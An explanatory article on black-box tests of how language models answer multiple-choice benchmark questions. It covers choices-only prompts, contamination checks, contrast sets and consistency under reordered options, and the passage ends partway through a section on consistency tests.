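# Black-box analysis of how language models answer multiple-choice questions

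## What a multiple-choice score shows, and what a tester can see

In multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), a language model receives a question and a list of options and must pick the best one. Developers and researchers rely heavily on this task to measure what models can do. An MCQA benchmark is a fixed collection of these questions with an answer key, and a model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of questions on which its choice matches the key. The format is popular mostly because a program can mark thousands of answers in seconds, without anyone having to judge the quality of an essay.

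The multiple-choice format comes from human testing. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces it to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Language researchers later borrowed exam questions to test their own systems, and the format is still common. By the paper's count, multiple-choice tasks make up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a large evaluation suite, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. By contrast, the paper estimates that at most about 7% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare things. A multiple-choice score is better evidence of how well a model chooses among given answers than of how well it produces its own, since models that recognise a good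 answer do not always generate one.

Even as a measure of choosing, accuracy only counts right choices and doesn't show how the model arrived at them. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) released a set of altered prompts for testing explanations of those choices using only the model's inputs and outputs.

Take an invented item of the kind that such tests use:

> Four spoons, alike except in material, stand in a pot of hot soup. Which handle gets hot first?
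>
> (A) the wooden one
> (B) the glass one
> (C) the steel one
> (D) the plastic one

The two sentences at the top are the question. The steel spoon is the gold answer, the option that the answer key marks as correct, because steel conducts heat much better than the other three materials. The wooden, glass and plastic spoons are distractors, options that the item's writer intends to be wrong. The letters A to D are arbitrary labels, and the steel spoon would still be correct if it were listed under A. So a model that can work out that steel is correct still has to match "steel" to "C". Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, treat this step as a separate skill and call it by an existing name, symbol binding.

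### Three ways to read an answer

What counts as "the model's answer" depends on how the tester reads it, and there are three common ways.

The simplest way to get a model's answer is to let it write. The prompt contains the question and the labelled options and ends with the word "Answer:", the model generates some text, and a program looks for a letter in it. Balepur and colleagues did this in their 2024 study. The model may reason at length before giving a letter, or may give no usable letter, so the tester needs a rule for finding the answer and another for handling replies without one.

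A second way skips the writing. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The tester can stop at the point where the letter is due and compare the four labels:

chosen label = whichever of A, B, C, D has the highest p(label | prompt)

Suppose that on the spoon item the probabilities are 0.05 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.02 for D, with the other 0.30 spread over tokens such as "The". The reading is C, the most probable label. This method always yields a valid label and also gives the margin, which a written "C" does not show.

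The third reading does without labels. The tester gives the model the question alone, appends the full text of one option, and adds up the log probabilities of that option's tokens. NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* recommends the approach for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. For an option made of tokens t₁, t₂, … tₙ after a question q,

score(option) = log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | q, t₁, … tₙ₋₁)

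The tester repeats this for each option and takes the one with the highest score as the model's answer. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower. Suppose "the wooden one" has three tokens and a total of −6, while the gold answer, reworded as "the one made of stainless steel", has six tokens and a total of −9. The raw sum favours wood, but dividing by the number of tokens gives averages of −2 and −1.5, which favour steel. Two testers can therefore get different answers from the same model on the same item without either making a mistake.

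The third reading also sets a different task, because the model gets each option separately and cannot compare them. According to Balepur and colleagues' 2025 paper, scoring each option separately was the usual practice until researchers showed in 2023 that putting the question and all the options in one prompt worked well and was closer to how people take exams. Old and new scores on the same benchmark may therefore be hard to compare.

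### What commercial interfaces return

Reading the letter the model writes requires only its text output. Comparing labels requires the probabilities of the candidates at a single position in that output. Scoring full options requires the probabilities of words supplied by the tester rather than written by the model. This is why NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* specifies, for benchmarks including ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a "completions" interface that supports both log probabilities and echo, which returns the prompt along with the output. The documentation of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, also limits likelihood and multiple-choice tasks to completions interfaces and rules out chat ones.

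Chat interfaces have offered part of this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes log probabilities for output tokens, with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. Twenty is normally enough to cover four answer labels, but these alternatives don't help a tester find the likelihood of a full answer such as "the one made of stainless steel" if the model wrote something else.

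In 2026 several leading models no longer return any log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop requests for them unless a model's reasoning effort is set to "none". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability request as "Ignored" and the matching field in the response as "Always empty". Google once promoted the feature with a how-to guide, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Later, in a Google forum thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt reported getting log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that this is intended for the 3.X models.

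A tester who sees only text can recover some of the lost information by asking the same question many times. If the spoon item goes to the model 100 times and the answer is C on 60 of them, the estimated probability of C is 0.60, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05. This takes a hundred calls for one item and reveals little about rare answers. It also measures something slightly different from the second reading. When a model reasons before it answers, the count averages over many reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards its answer), whereas a label probability applies to one exact prompt.

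If a model's weights are public, a tester can run a copy and see the text it produces, the probability of any token, and the internal activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model computes. A white-box method reads or changes those activations or the weights. A black-box method uses only the model's input and output, which includes token probabilities if the interface returns them. A black-box method can also be used on a model with public weights. All four models in the 2024 study (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) have public weights, but Balepur and colleagues did not use the internals. Anyone can therefore send the same kind of prompt to a closed model and read the letters it returns.

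### Baselines and the three benchmarks

An accuracy score should be compared with a baseline. The random baseline is the expected score from blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of options, or 25% for four options and 10% for ten. The majority baseline is the score from always choosing the label that is most often correct in the benchmark. If C is correct on 280 of 1,000 items, always answering C scores 28%. The majority baseline is never lower than the random baseline, and Balepur and colleagues used it for comparison in 2024. Wiegreffe and colleagues made the two baselines equal by presenting each item four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, so that always choosing the same letter scores exactly 25%.

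Guessing also raises the scores of models that know some of the answers. If a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option items and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 70% would then mean that the model knows 60% of the answers. The true share could be lower, because a model can do better than guess blindly. A model that can rule out wood and plastic is guessing between two options, and one that picks up hints from the wording of the options may beat 25% without understanding the question.

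Three benchmarks recur in this research. ARC has school science questions much like the spoon item, and researchers mostly use its harder part, ARC-Challenge. CodeSOTA's *LLM evaluation* (2026), which tracks MMLU, describes it as four-choice questions across 57 subjects. A harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking how a short description of an everyday situation continues. People wrote its gold answers and a model wrote its distractors, so an option's style can hint at whether it is correct.

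LM Market Cap, a site that tracks model scores, flags all three benchmarks as saturated, meaning roughly that the best models score too close together near the top for the benchmark to tell them apart. Atlan, a software company, cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) as putting frontier models above 88% on MMLU. These models have less room to improve than that score suggests. Atlan also relays an estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in the answer key, and a model with flawless knowledge would lose marks on those questions for answering correctly.

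Models are also catching up with people on newer multiple-choice tests. SimpleBench, which has just over 200 questions involving tricks and everyday reasoning, was built around the finding that ordinary people beat every model. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from only nine participants. Its makers have since struck out the statement that this score beat every tested model, the best of which was then Claude Fable at 81.9%.

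The top models score near the ceiling on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, so these benchmarks are poor tools for ranking them. This saturation matters less for studying how a model chooses its answers, because models can reach such scores in very different ways.

### Behaviour, strategy and mechanism

Discussions of how a model answers often mix up claims about behaviour, strategy and mechanism. Behaviour is how the model's answers change with the input. For example, a model might pick the steel spoon, and pick it again when the tester moves steel from C to A. A claim about strategy describes the procedure the model follows, such as comparing how well the four materials conduct heat. A claim about mechanism describes the internal parts that carry out that procedure, such as particular layers that determine which letter the model gives.

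Different strategies can produce the same answers. In the spoon item, steel is the only metal on the list, so a model could answer correctly either by comparing conductivity or by picking the odd one out and ignoring the soup. Reordering the options would not separate these strategies, so the tester has to find an input on which they give different results. One way is to replace the glass spoon with a copper one. Copper conducts heat better than steel, so comparing conductivity now leads to copper, while "pick the only metal" no longer selects a single option. If the model switches to copper, that is evidence against the odd-one-out account. It does not establish the conductivity account, since the model might just associate the word "copper" with hot pans. This method can rule out only the strategies that somebody thought to test.

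Looking inside the model does not necessarily settle the matter either. Wiegreffe and colleagues copied internal activations between runs of the same item with the gold answer in different positions, and traced the choice of letter to a few middle layers. This is direct evidence about mechanism, but it would not show whether a model chose steel because of its conductivity or its oddness. They describe black-box prompting studies as complementary to their work, which seems right because the two kinds of study mostly answer different questions.

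A tester using a black-box suite observes a model's behaviour and infers its strategy, without seeing the mechanism directly. The wording of an inference should reflect how strong it is. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues found that a model's judgements of single options could not fully account for its accuracy, and they wrote that the result was "hinting" that models use relations among the options. They had observed the accuracy gap and inferred a strategy that would explain it.

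## Withholding the question: the 2024 analysis suite

Someone who has not read the question should do no better on a multiple-choice item than a blind guess. A partial-input test withholds part of the item, in this case the question, to see how the model scores without it. Researchers had run such tests on an older language task for several years before Balepur and colleagues tried them on prompted language models in 2024.

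### The forerunner in language inference

In the older task, natural language inference, a system labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so it should not be predictable from the hypothesis alone. In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, and both found that the classifiers could often predict the label.

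Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of items correctly on SNLI, a large collection of inference items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The clues came from the habits of crowd workers, who had to write one hypothesis per label for each premise. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the neutral hypothesis adds a motive (she is providing for her family) and the contradiction contains the word "not". Across the collection, long hypotheses tend to be neutral, and "sleeping" points to contradiction because it is incompatible with almost any activity in a photo caption.

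Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. To find give-away words, they computed how often a word w goes with a label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In SNLI, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in a contradiction, so its score for that label is 1.00. But a classifier can also succeed without the premise by using knowledge about the world. In one dataset, which asks whether a participant in an event was sentient, the classifier accepted this for "Experts" and rejected it for "The campaign". The 2024 study faces the same difficulty, because a high score on partial input may come from a shortcut (a cue that lets a model find the answer without the skill the item is meant to test) or from something closer to reasoning.

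### The choices-only prompt

The inference classifiers learned their shortcuts from large sets of labelled examples. Balepur and colleagues tested whether a language model could do something similar from a prompt with only a few examples. Their choices-only prompt lists the four options under their letters and ends with "Answer:". For the spoon item, the model would see the options wood, glass, steel and plastic, but not the question.

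The 2024 study tested LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2 on 1,165 ARC items, 14,032 MMLU items and 10,042 HellaSwag items, all with four options. Each prompt began with solved examples (few-shot prompting). ARC prompts had 25 examples (20 for Falcon, which could not fit more), HellaSwag prompts had 10 and MMLU prompts had 5. The examples followed the format of the test item, so those in a choices-only prompt showed the options and the correct letter but no question. A model could learn something from them about what correct options look like. The study suggests using prompts without examples to limit this.

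The whole suite consists of the normal prompt and nine variations on it. Applied to the spoon item, they look like this:

| Prompt | What the model sees | What it has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Full | the question and all four options | a letter |
| Choices-only | all four options | a letter |
| Gold choices | the question, with "the steel one" after every letter | a letter |
| Empty choices | the question and four letters with nothing after them | a letter |
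| No choices | the question | a letter |
| Individual full | the question and one option | True or False |
| Individual choices-only | one option | True or False |
| Question generation | all four options | a question, then a letter |
| Self-ask | the generated question and all four options | a letter |
| Random question | a question from another item and all four options | a letter |

Unusual prompts sometimes produce invalid replies, such as "E" when there are four options. The authors scored each invalid reply 0.25, the expected score of a blind guess, because they thought the prompt was more likely to be at fault than the model. More than 95% of replies were valid in 100 of the 108 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt format for which they report validity. The lowest rate was 67.4%, for Phi-2 answering guessed questions on HellaSwag. The study's claims still held when invalid replies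 were marked wrong.

Given only the answer options, the models significantly beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was LLaMA-2's on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline. Among the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the larger ones scored higher.

So the options carry information about the answer, and these models could extract some of it, but the result does not show what kind of information it was. For comparison, the authors trained an older, smaller model, T5-Large, to answer from the options alone. On HellaSwag it reached 72.1%, well above any of the prompted models, which fits the idea that human-written answers and machine-written distractors differ in style. On ARC it stayed close to the majority baseline. The authors conclude that the larger models' success on ARC draws on knowledge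 from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) rather than on statistical quirks of the dataset.

That conclusion is plausible but is based on the failure of one trained model. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on options alone and got 87% on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU. They point out that any single classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on how well right answers can be told from wrong ones using the options alone. A stronger classifier might find cues in ARC that T5 missed.

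Prompting also detects shortcuts less well than training does. On MMLU-Pro, where random guessing scores 10%, Chandak and colleagues got 23% by prompting the same Qwen model with only the options and 41% after training it. Prompted models do worse without the question on GoldenSwag, another group's cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored 93% on it, higher than on HellaSwag. A low choices-only score from prompting is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is free of shortcuts.

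### Has the model seen the item before?

Items from public benchmarks can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. If the spoon item was in a model's training data, the model may have learned that the answer is C and could then choose it without using the question or any facts about spoons.

Balepur and colleagues wrote three prompts to test whether models had memorised the answer letters. One repeats the text of the correct answer after every letter, another leaves the text after each letter blank, and the last omits the options altogether. Nothing in these prompts favours one letter over another, so a model can beat the majority baseline only by remembering which letter was correct. Across all the models and benchmarks, accuracy rose above that baseline only once, and barely.

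This is decent evidence against exact recall, the idea that the models had memorized each question with its answer letter and were repeating the letter. The authors acknowledge that the prompts would not detect a model trained on the test set with the options shuffled.

A model may also remember that the answer to the soup question is steel without remembering the letter. None of the three prompts would detect this, since "steel" appears after every letter or after none. All three prompts also keep the question and remove the list of four different options, whereas the choices-only prompt keeps the list and removes the question. If the model remembers the list "wood, glass, steel, plastic" followed by C, the list would trigger the memory, but the question might not. Shuffling the options in the choices-only prompt would be a more direct test, because a remembered letter would then usually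 be wrong.

### Judging one option at a time

Next the authors considered two ways a model could choose from the options alone. It might favour steel because that option looks correct regardless of the others, which they call an individual prior. Or it might pick steel as the odd one out, which requires seeing the other options. They call this group dynamics, and they use the term meta-strategy for any procedure that reasons over the whole set of options.

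To separate individual priors from comparison between options, Balepur and colleagues showed the model one option at a time, with and without the question, and asked whether it was correct (True or False). A model that sees a single option cannot compare it with the others, so its performance without the question must come from individual priors.

Four True-or-False judgements are not directly comparable with one choice among four. The authors therefore converted them with a rule based on elimination testing, an exam format in which candidates cross out the options they believe to be wrong. Let T be the set of options that the model marks True:

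- score = 0.25 if T is empty
- score = 0 if T is not empty and the gold answer is not in it
- score = 1 / |T| if the gold answer is in T, where |T| is the number of options marked True

Suppose the gold answer is steel and the model marks steel and glass as True. The item scores 1/2, the expected score from choosing between the two at random. If the model marks only glass, the item scores 0. If it marks none or all of the four options, the item scores 0.25, the expected score from a random guess.

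Under this rule, uninformed marking scores 25% on average, the same as uninformed choosing. If a model marks k of the four options and its marks are unrelated to the truth, the gold answer is among them with probability k/4 and the model then earns 1/k, so its expected score is 1/4 for any k.

Falcon did so badly at the True-or-False task, even with the question, that the authors left it out of the comparison. On ARC and MMLU, the other three models scored lower when judging single options without the question than with the choices-only prompt. Seeing the options together helped, which weakens the idea that individual priors fully explain choices-only accuracy. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 again did better with the choices-only prompt, even than when it judged single options with the question. But Mixtral and Phi-2 did better judging single options. Individual priors may explain most of those two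 models' choices-only accuracy on HellaSwag, and the dataset's long options may have made the choices-only prompt hard for them.

The authors take the gap on ARC and MMLU as a hint of group dynamics, but part of it may come from information about confidence that True/False answers discard. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for steel and 0.6 for glass. It marks both as true, and the conversion rule awards 1/2. If it instead picked the option with the higher probability, it would score 1, still without considering how the options relate to each other. The gap also depends on decoding settings. When the authors made LLaMA-2 always produce its most probable token, its single-option scores rose on all three benchmarks, though not enough to account for the choices-only scores.

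### Options that people write about more

An individual prior may come from how much text there is about each option. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured this without asking a language model to answer anything. For an item with the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, their program joins the options into one search query, leaving out the question, and retrieves the five Wikipedia passages closest to it in meaning. It then assigns each passage to the option it most resembles. If three of the five passages go to Paris, its prevalence is 0.6.

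They applied the measure to exam questions from two university courses and to SciQ, a public set of science questions. They calculated the score a test-taker would get by always picking the most prevalent option, and also used language models to write new distractors for the same questions.

| Question set | Random guessing | Original distractors | Distractors by Qwen3-80B | Distractors by GPT-OSS-120B |
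|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, 3 options | 33.3% | 34.2% | 42.0% | 33.2% |
| Biopsychology, 4 options | 25.0% | 30.9% | 38.5% | 25.9% |
| Immunopharmacology, 4 options | 25.0% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 26.2% |
| SciQ, 4 options | 25.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 19.4% |

Picking the most prevalent option gains between 0.9 and 9.0 points with the original distractors. People wrote these, with some suggestions from a small model for SciQ. The SciQ gain is solid, at more than six standard errors on 939 questions, but the immunopharmacology gain is only a little over one standard error on 489. With distractors from language models, the result depends on the model. The strategy works even better with Qwen3-80B's distractors in three of the four sets, but it does worse than guessing on SciQ with GPT-OSS-120B's.

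Correct answers were also more prevalent in textbooks, but Zotos and colleagues found no consistent difference in BEIR, a broader collection that includes news articles and forum threads, so we can't conclude that correct answers are more common in web text generally. Prevalence is also different from fame. When the researchers asked people which option the general public would be most likely to recognise, respondents tended, if anything, to pick the less prevalent ones.

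The study shows that some exam questions contain a cue, but not that any language model uses it, and it did not cover ARC, MMLU or HellaSwag. Still, if a rule this crude can gain nine points, random guessing is too low a baseline. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, a 2026 paper, already includes a higher one, which scores about 28% by picking whichever option was most often correct in the training data, without reading the question.

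### Guessing the missing question

Someone who sees only the answer options wood, glass, steel and plastic might guess that the question is about conducting heat or electricity, and pick steel. This is abduction, or inference from an observation to its best explanation. The suite tests it in two steps. The model first reads the options and writes a question that would fit them. Then, in a new prompt, it receives its own question with the same options and chooses a letter.

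The model could ignore the guessed question in the second step and answer from the options as before. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues replaced the guessed question with a random one from elsewhere in the test set. Accuracy was lower with the random question in 11 of 12 cases, so the guessed questions seem to have carried some useful information. However, Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a random question might mislead the model, in which case a guessed question could score higher without helping. Comparing guessed questions with no question at all avoids this problem. On ARC and MMLU, the guessed question left accuracy close to the choices-only score. On HellaSwag, it raised accuracy above that score for Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2.

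Similar accuracy could mean that a model given only the options silently guesses the question anyway. If so, the two methods should succeed and fail on the same items. The authors measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which both methods are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their successes were unrelated. The mean kappa over the 12 cases was 0.32, ranging from 0.15 for Falcon on MMLU to 0.46 for Phi-2 on HellaSwag. If each method answers half the items correctly, pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.32 means that the methods agree on 66% of items instead of 50%.

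The authors call this moderate agreement and suggest that guessing the question may be one strategy among several. Even that may claim too much, because kappa cannot distinguish agreement caused by a shared strategy from agreement caused by easy items. Both methods see the same options, so an item whose gold answer stands out will be easy for both, whether or not the model guesses a question in the choices-only case.

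The researchers read the questions LLaMA-2 had guessed for 100 ARC items, 50 on which its two-step method had reached the gold answer and 50 on which it had not. In 43 of the 50 successes, at least one option answered the guessed question. Of those 43 questions, 18 (42%) matched the original, meaning that they tested the same knowledge. None of the guessed questions from the failures matched.

One original question, for example, asks what happens to a wooden log when it burns, and LLaMA-2 guessed a question about what happens to the energy stored in burning wood. Other successes involved more luck. Given a list of body systems, Falcon guessed that the question was about hormones and chose the endocrine system. The real question was about body temperature, but the endocrine system was also the correct answer to that. One failure resembles the spoon item. Given the options aluminium, copper,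 plastic and water, LLaMA-2 guessed that the question asked for the best conductor of electricity. The real question asked which was least likely to let electricity flow, and the answer was plastic.

The 42% is a share of selected successes, so it does not mean that LLaMA-2 could recover 42% of ARC's questions. In a separate sample of 100 cases not selected for success, 28% of guessed questions matched the original, 57% did not match but had an answer among the options, and 15% had no answer among them. The 42% is also based on 43 cases, which gives it a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The authors judged the matches themselves. The other models had lower match rates, with 38% for Falcon and Mixtral and 18% for Phi-2.

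For the guesses that did not match, a person with access to Google marked every option that answered the guessed question. Using the same scoring as before, one divided by the number of options marked, the average score was 0.293. The authors take this as a sign that even wrong guesses lean towards the gold answer, but with 57 cases, a score 0.043 above chance is well within sampling error.

In this part of the study, LLaMA-2 could sometimes work out roughly what the question was, which weakens the assumption that a model that succeeds without the question must be using a surface cue. But it did so when prompted to, which is weak evidence that it does the same when given only the options. In more than half of the 43 successes, the question it came up with also did not match the original, so cues in the wording or luck could explain many of them.

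### Inference or memory?

A model might also produce the right question because it was in its training data. Balepur and colleagues thought exact memorisation unlikely because none of LLaMA-2's matches repeated the original wording. In *From Small to Large*, however, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) treated success as a possible sign of contamination. They asked twelve newer models to reconstruct 2,576 medical exam questions from the options, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each attempt had the same meaning as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%.

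These rates alone are consistent with either reading, so Nananukul and Kejriwal ran two further checks. In the first, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read 120 of the successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. That check is weak because the prompt had specified a minimal question with no invented patient details.

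The second check is better. The models had to complete 180 questions from their first halves, sometimes with the dataset's name and sometimes without it. If they had memorised the text, the name should have helped. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the true ending, they averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Close copies of the ending were rare either way. This favours inference over verbatim recall, at least for these questions, though a model could still remember the gist of a question it had seen.

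### The limits of the 2024 study

The authors list several limits. They tested no closed models, because the full analysis meant running each benchmark 16 times, and MMLU and HellaSwag each have more than 10,000 items. They used the first prompts and settings they tried, and expect that tuning would raise the choices-only scores. Each result comes from a single run. They also did not use token probabilities, which would have added the confidence information that the True-or-False comparison lacks.

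The scores are dated because they describe four models that were current in early 2024, and researchers have since run choices-only tests on reasoning models released in 2025. The prompts are less dated, and Balepur and colleagues recommended that benchmark reports include choices-only accuracy as a tougher baseline than the majority baseline.

A model that scores high on the choices alone may still read the question carefully when it has one. Researchers had already met this problem in natural language inference. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best full model they tested scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on cues that give away the answer.

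Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took items that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. Models given both sentences could still use the premise, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, extended the approach to more tasks and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

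## Changing the content: does the model use the question when it has it?

A model that answers correctly without the question may or may not use the question when it has one. To find out, the tester has to show the model a complete item with part of its content changed, so that a model that uses the question would answer differently from one that ignores it.

### Two questions for the same options

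Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises have a counterpart in multiple choice. A contrast set, in this setting, is a collection of paired items that have the same options but different questions and different gold answers. Here is a pair based on the spoon item:

> Which handle gets hot first? (A) steel (B) wood
>
> Which handle stays cool longest? (A) steel (B) wood

The two items are identical to a model that ignores the question. If it always picks steel, it gets one right and one wrong. If it picks steel with probability p, its expected score is p on the first item and 1 − p on the second, which adds up to one out of two for any p. Its chance of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

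Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and a model that writes them may introduce biases. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found them in existing data instead. They started with 7,611 questions from six commonsense and science datasets. Their program linked two questions if the gold answer of each meant nearly the same as a distractor in the other, then looked for the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice. Each link in that set became a pair, with the two original questions and their two gold answers as the only options. The original answer keys already treat the second option as wrong, so nobody had to write or label anything new. This produced 410 pairs, or 820 questions.

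They gave 12 open-weight models both the question and the options, and compared the models' ranking on the original items with their ranking on the contrast set. A model that owed its high rank to the options alone should drop. They measured the similarity of the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Tau was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, which means about four and three pairs swapped order, respectively. Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none of the 12 models was a "choices-only cheater".

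That is good evidence about the ranking, but a ranking can't reveal a habit that all the models share. If all 12 relied on the options equally, their scores would fall together and their order would stay the same. Accuracy on the contrast set is more informative. If a model answers correctly from the question on a share u of the items and ignores the question on the rest, its expected accuracy is u + (1 − u)/2. A score of 80% would then mean that the model used the question on 60% of the items.

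Success on a contrast set shows that a model can use the question, but it is weaker evidence that the model does so on the original benchmark. Both options in each pair are gold answers from somewhere in the data, so the pairs contain no cue that distinguishes gold answers from distractors. A model could follow such a cue on the original items and use the question only when the cue is missing.

### Why a failed shortcut test doesn't clear a dataset

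Even when a model that sees only part of the input does no better than chance, a model that sees all of it may succeed without understanding it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by taking sentence pairs from SNLI and adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Code word A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral, and the other code words followed a similar scheme. Neither code word alone predicts the label, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the code, but a model that sees both can label every item without understanding either sentence.

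Real data has milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the items it had missed with the hypothesis alone. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding "camera" switched the classifier's answer from entailment to contradiction, presumably because people in photo captions smile at cameras.

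Contrast sets have the same weakness. A model that associates "hot" with steel and "cool" with wood would get both spoon questions right even if it had learned nothing about how heat travels. The test shows that something in the question affects the answer, but not that the model understood the question.

Whether items can be answered without the question also depends on the model tested. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took a Ukrainian judges' exam and removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer without the question. On the remaining 8,128 four-option items, with the question still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Haiku's low score was expected because the items had been filtered using its own answers.

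### Changing the options and keeping the answer

Another approach keeps the question and the gold answer but changes the distractors or the order of the options. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, made 26 versions of each of 1,273 five-option medical exam questions. Some versions shuffle the options. Others replace a distractor with "none of the above", or keep only the gold answer and one distractor, with or without "none of the above" as a third option.

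| Model | Accuracy on original items | Average accuracy over the versions | Share of items with every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

For three of the four models, the average is higher than the original score, probably because many versions have only two or three options. MedLlama3 scores nearly as high as GPT-4o on the original items, but it answers every version correctly for only 18% of them (last column).

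Getting all 26 versions right is a strict standard, though. A model that answers each version correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 26 right only 77% of the time (0.99²⁶). Occasional errors could therefore explain GPT-4o's drop from 0.85 to 0.73, but not MedLlama3's drop. MedLlama3 answered at least half of the versions correctly on 75% of the items, but at least 80% of the versions correctly on only 49%, so many of its answers changed with the other options.

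Cavalin and colleagues combine these figures into a single score by multiplying the original accuracy by a consistency index:

index = 1 − (original accuracy − share with every version right)

The subtraction favours weak models because their accuracy has less room to fall. BioMistral has a higher index than BioMedical Llama3 (0.73 compared with 0.58), but its all-versions score is only 29% of its original accuracy, compared with 42% for BioMedical Llama3. Dividing the all-versions score by the original accuracy would measure consistency more fairly.

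They also treat full consistency as a proxy for real knowledge, since a model has about a one in ten million chance of guessing ten five-option questions in a row. That rules out blind guessing, but not a steady preference for one answer. A model that picks "steel" because it looks like a right answer would pick it in every version without reading the question. The two-option versions are evidence against one shortcut, picking the odd one out, because neither steel nor wood is the odd one out when they are the only options.

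### Changing which answer is correct

A fixed preference for one option shows up only if the correct answer changes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models rewrite questions and then answer their own rewrites. In one test, the model changes the question so that none of the original options is correct and adds "none of the above". For instance, "What is 3 + 5?" with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11 becomes "What is 3 + 15?" In the other test, the model keeps the options and rewrites the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct, which makes the old and new questions a contrast pair. For instance, if London is listed just before Paris, "What is the capital of France?" becomes "What is the capital of England?"

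They scored multiple-choice items only where the model had answered the original correctly, so ignorance of the original fact shouldn't explain a failure. They also corrected for chance:

score = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

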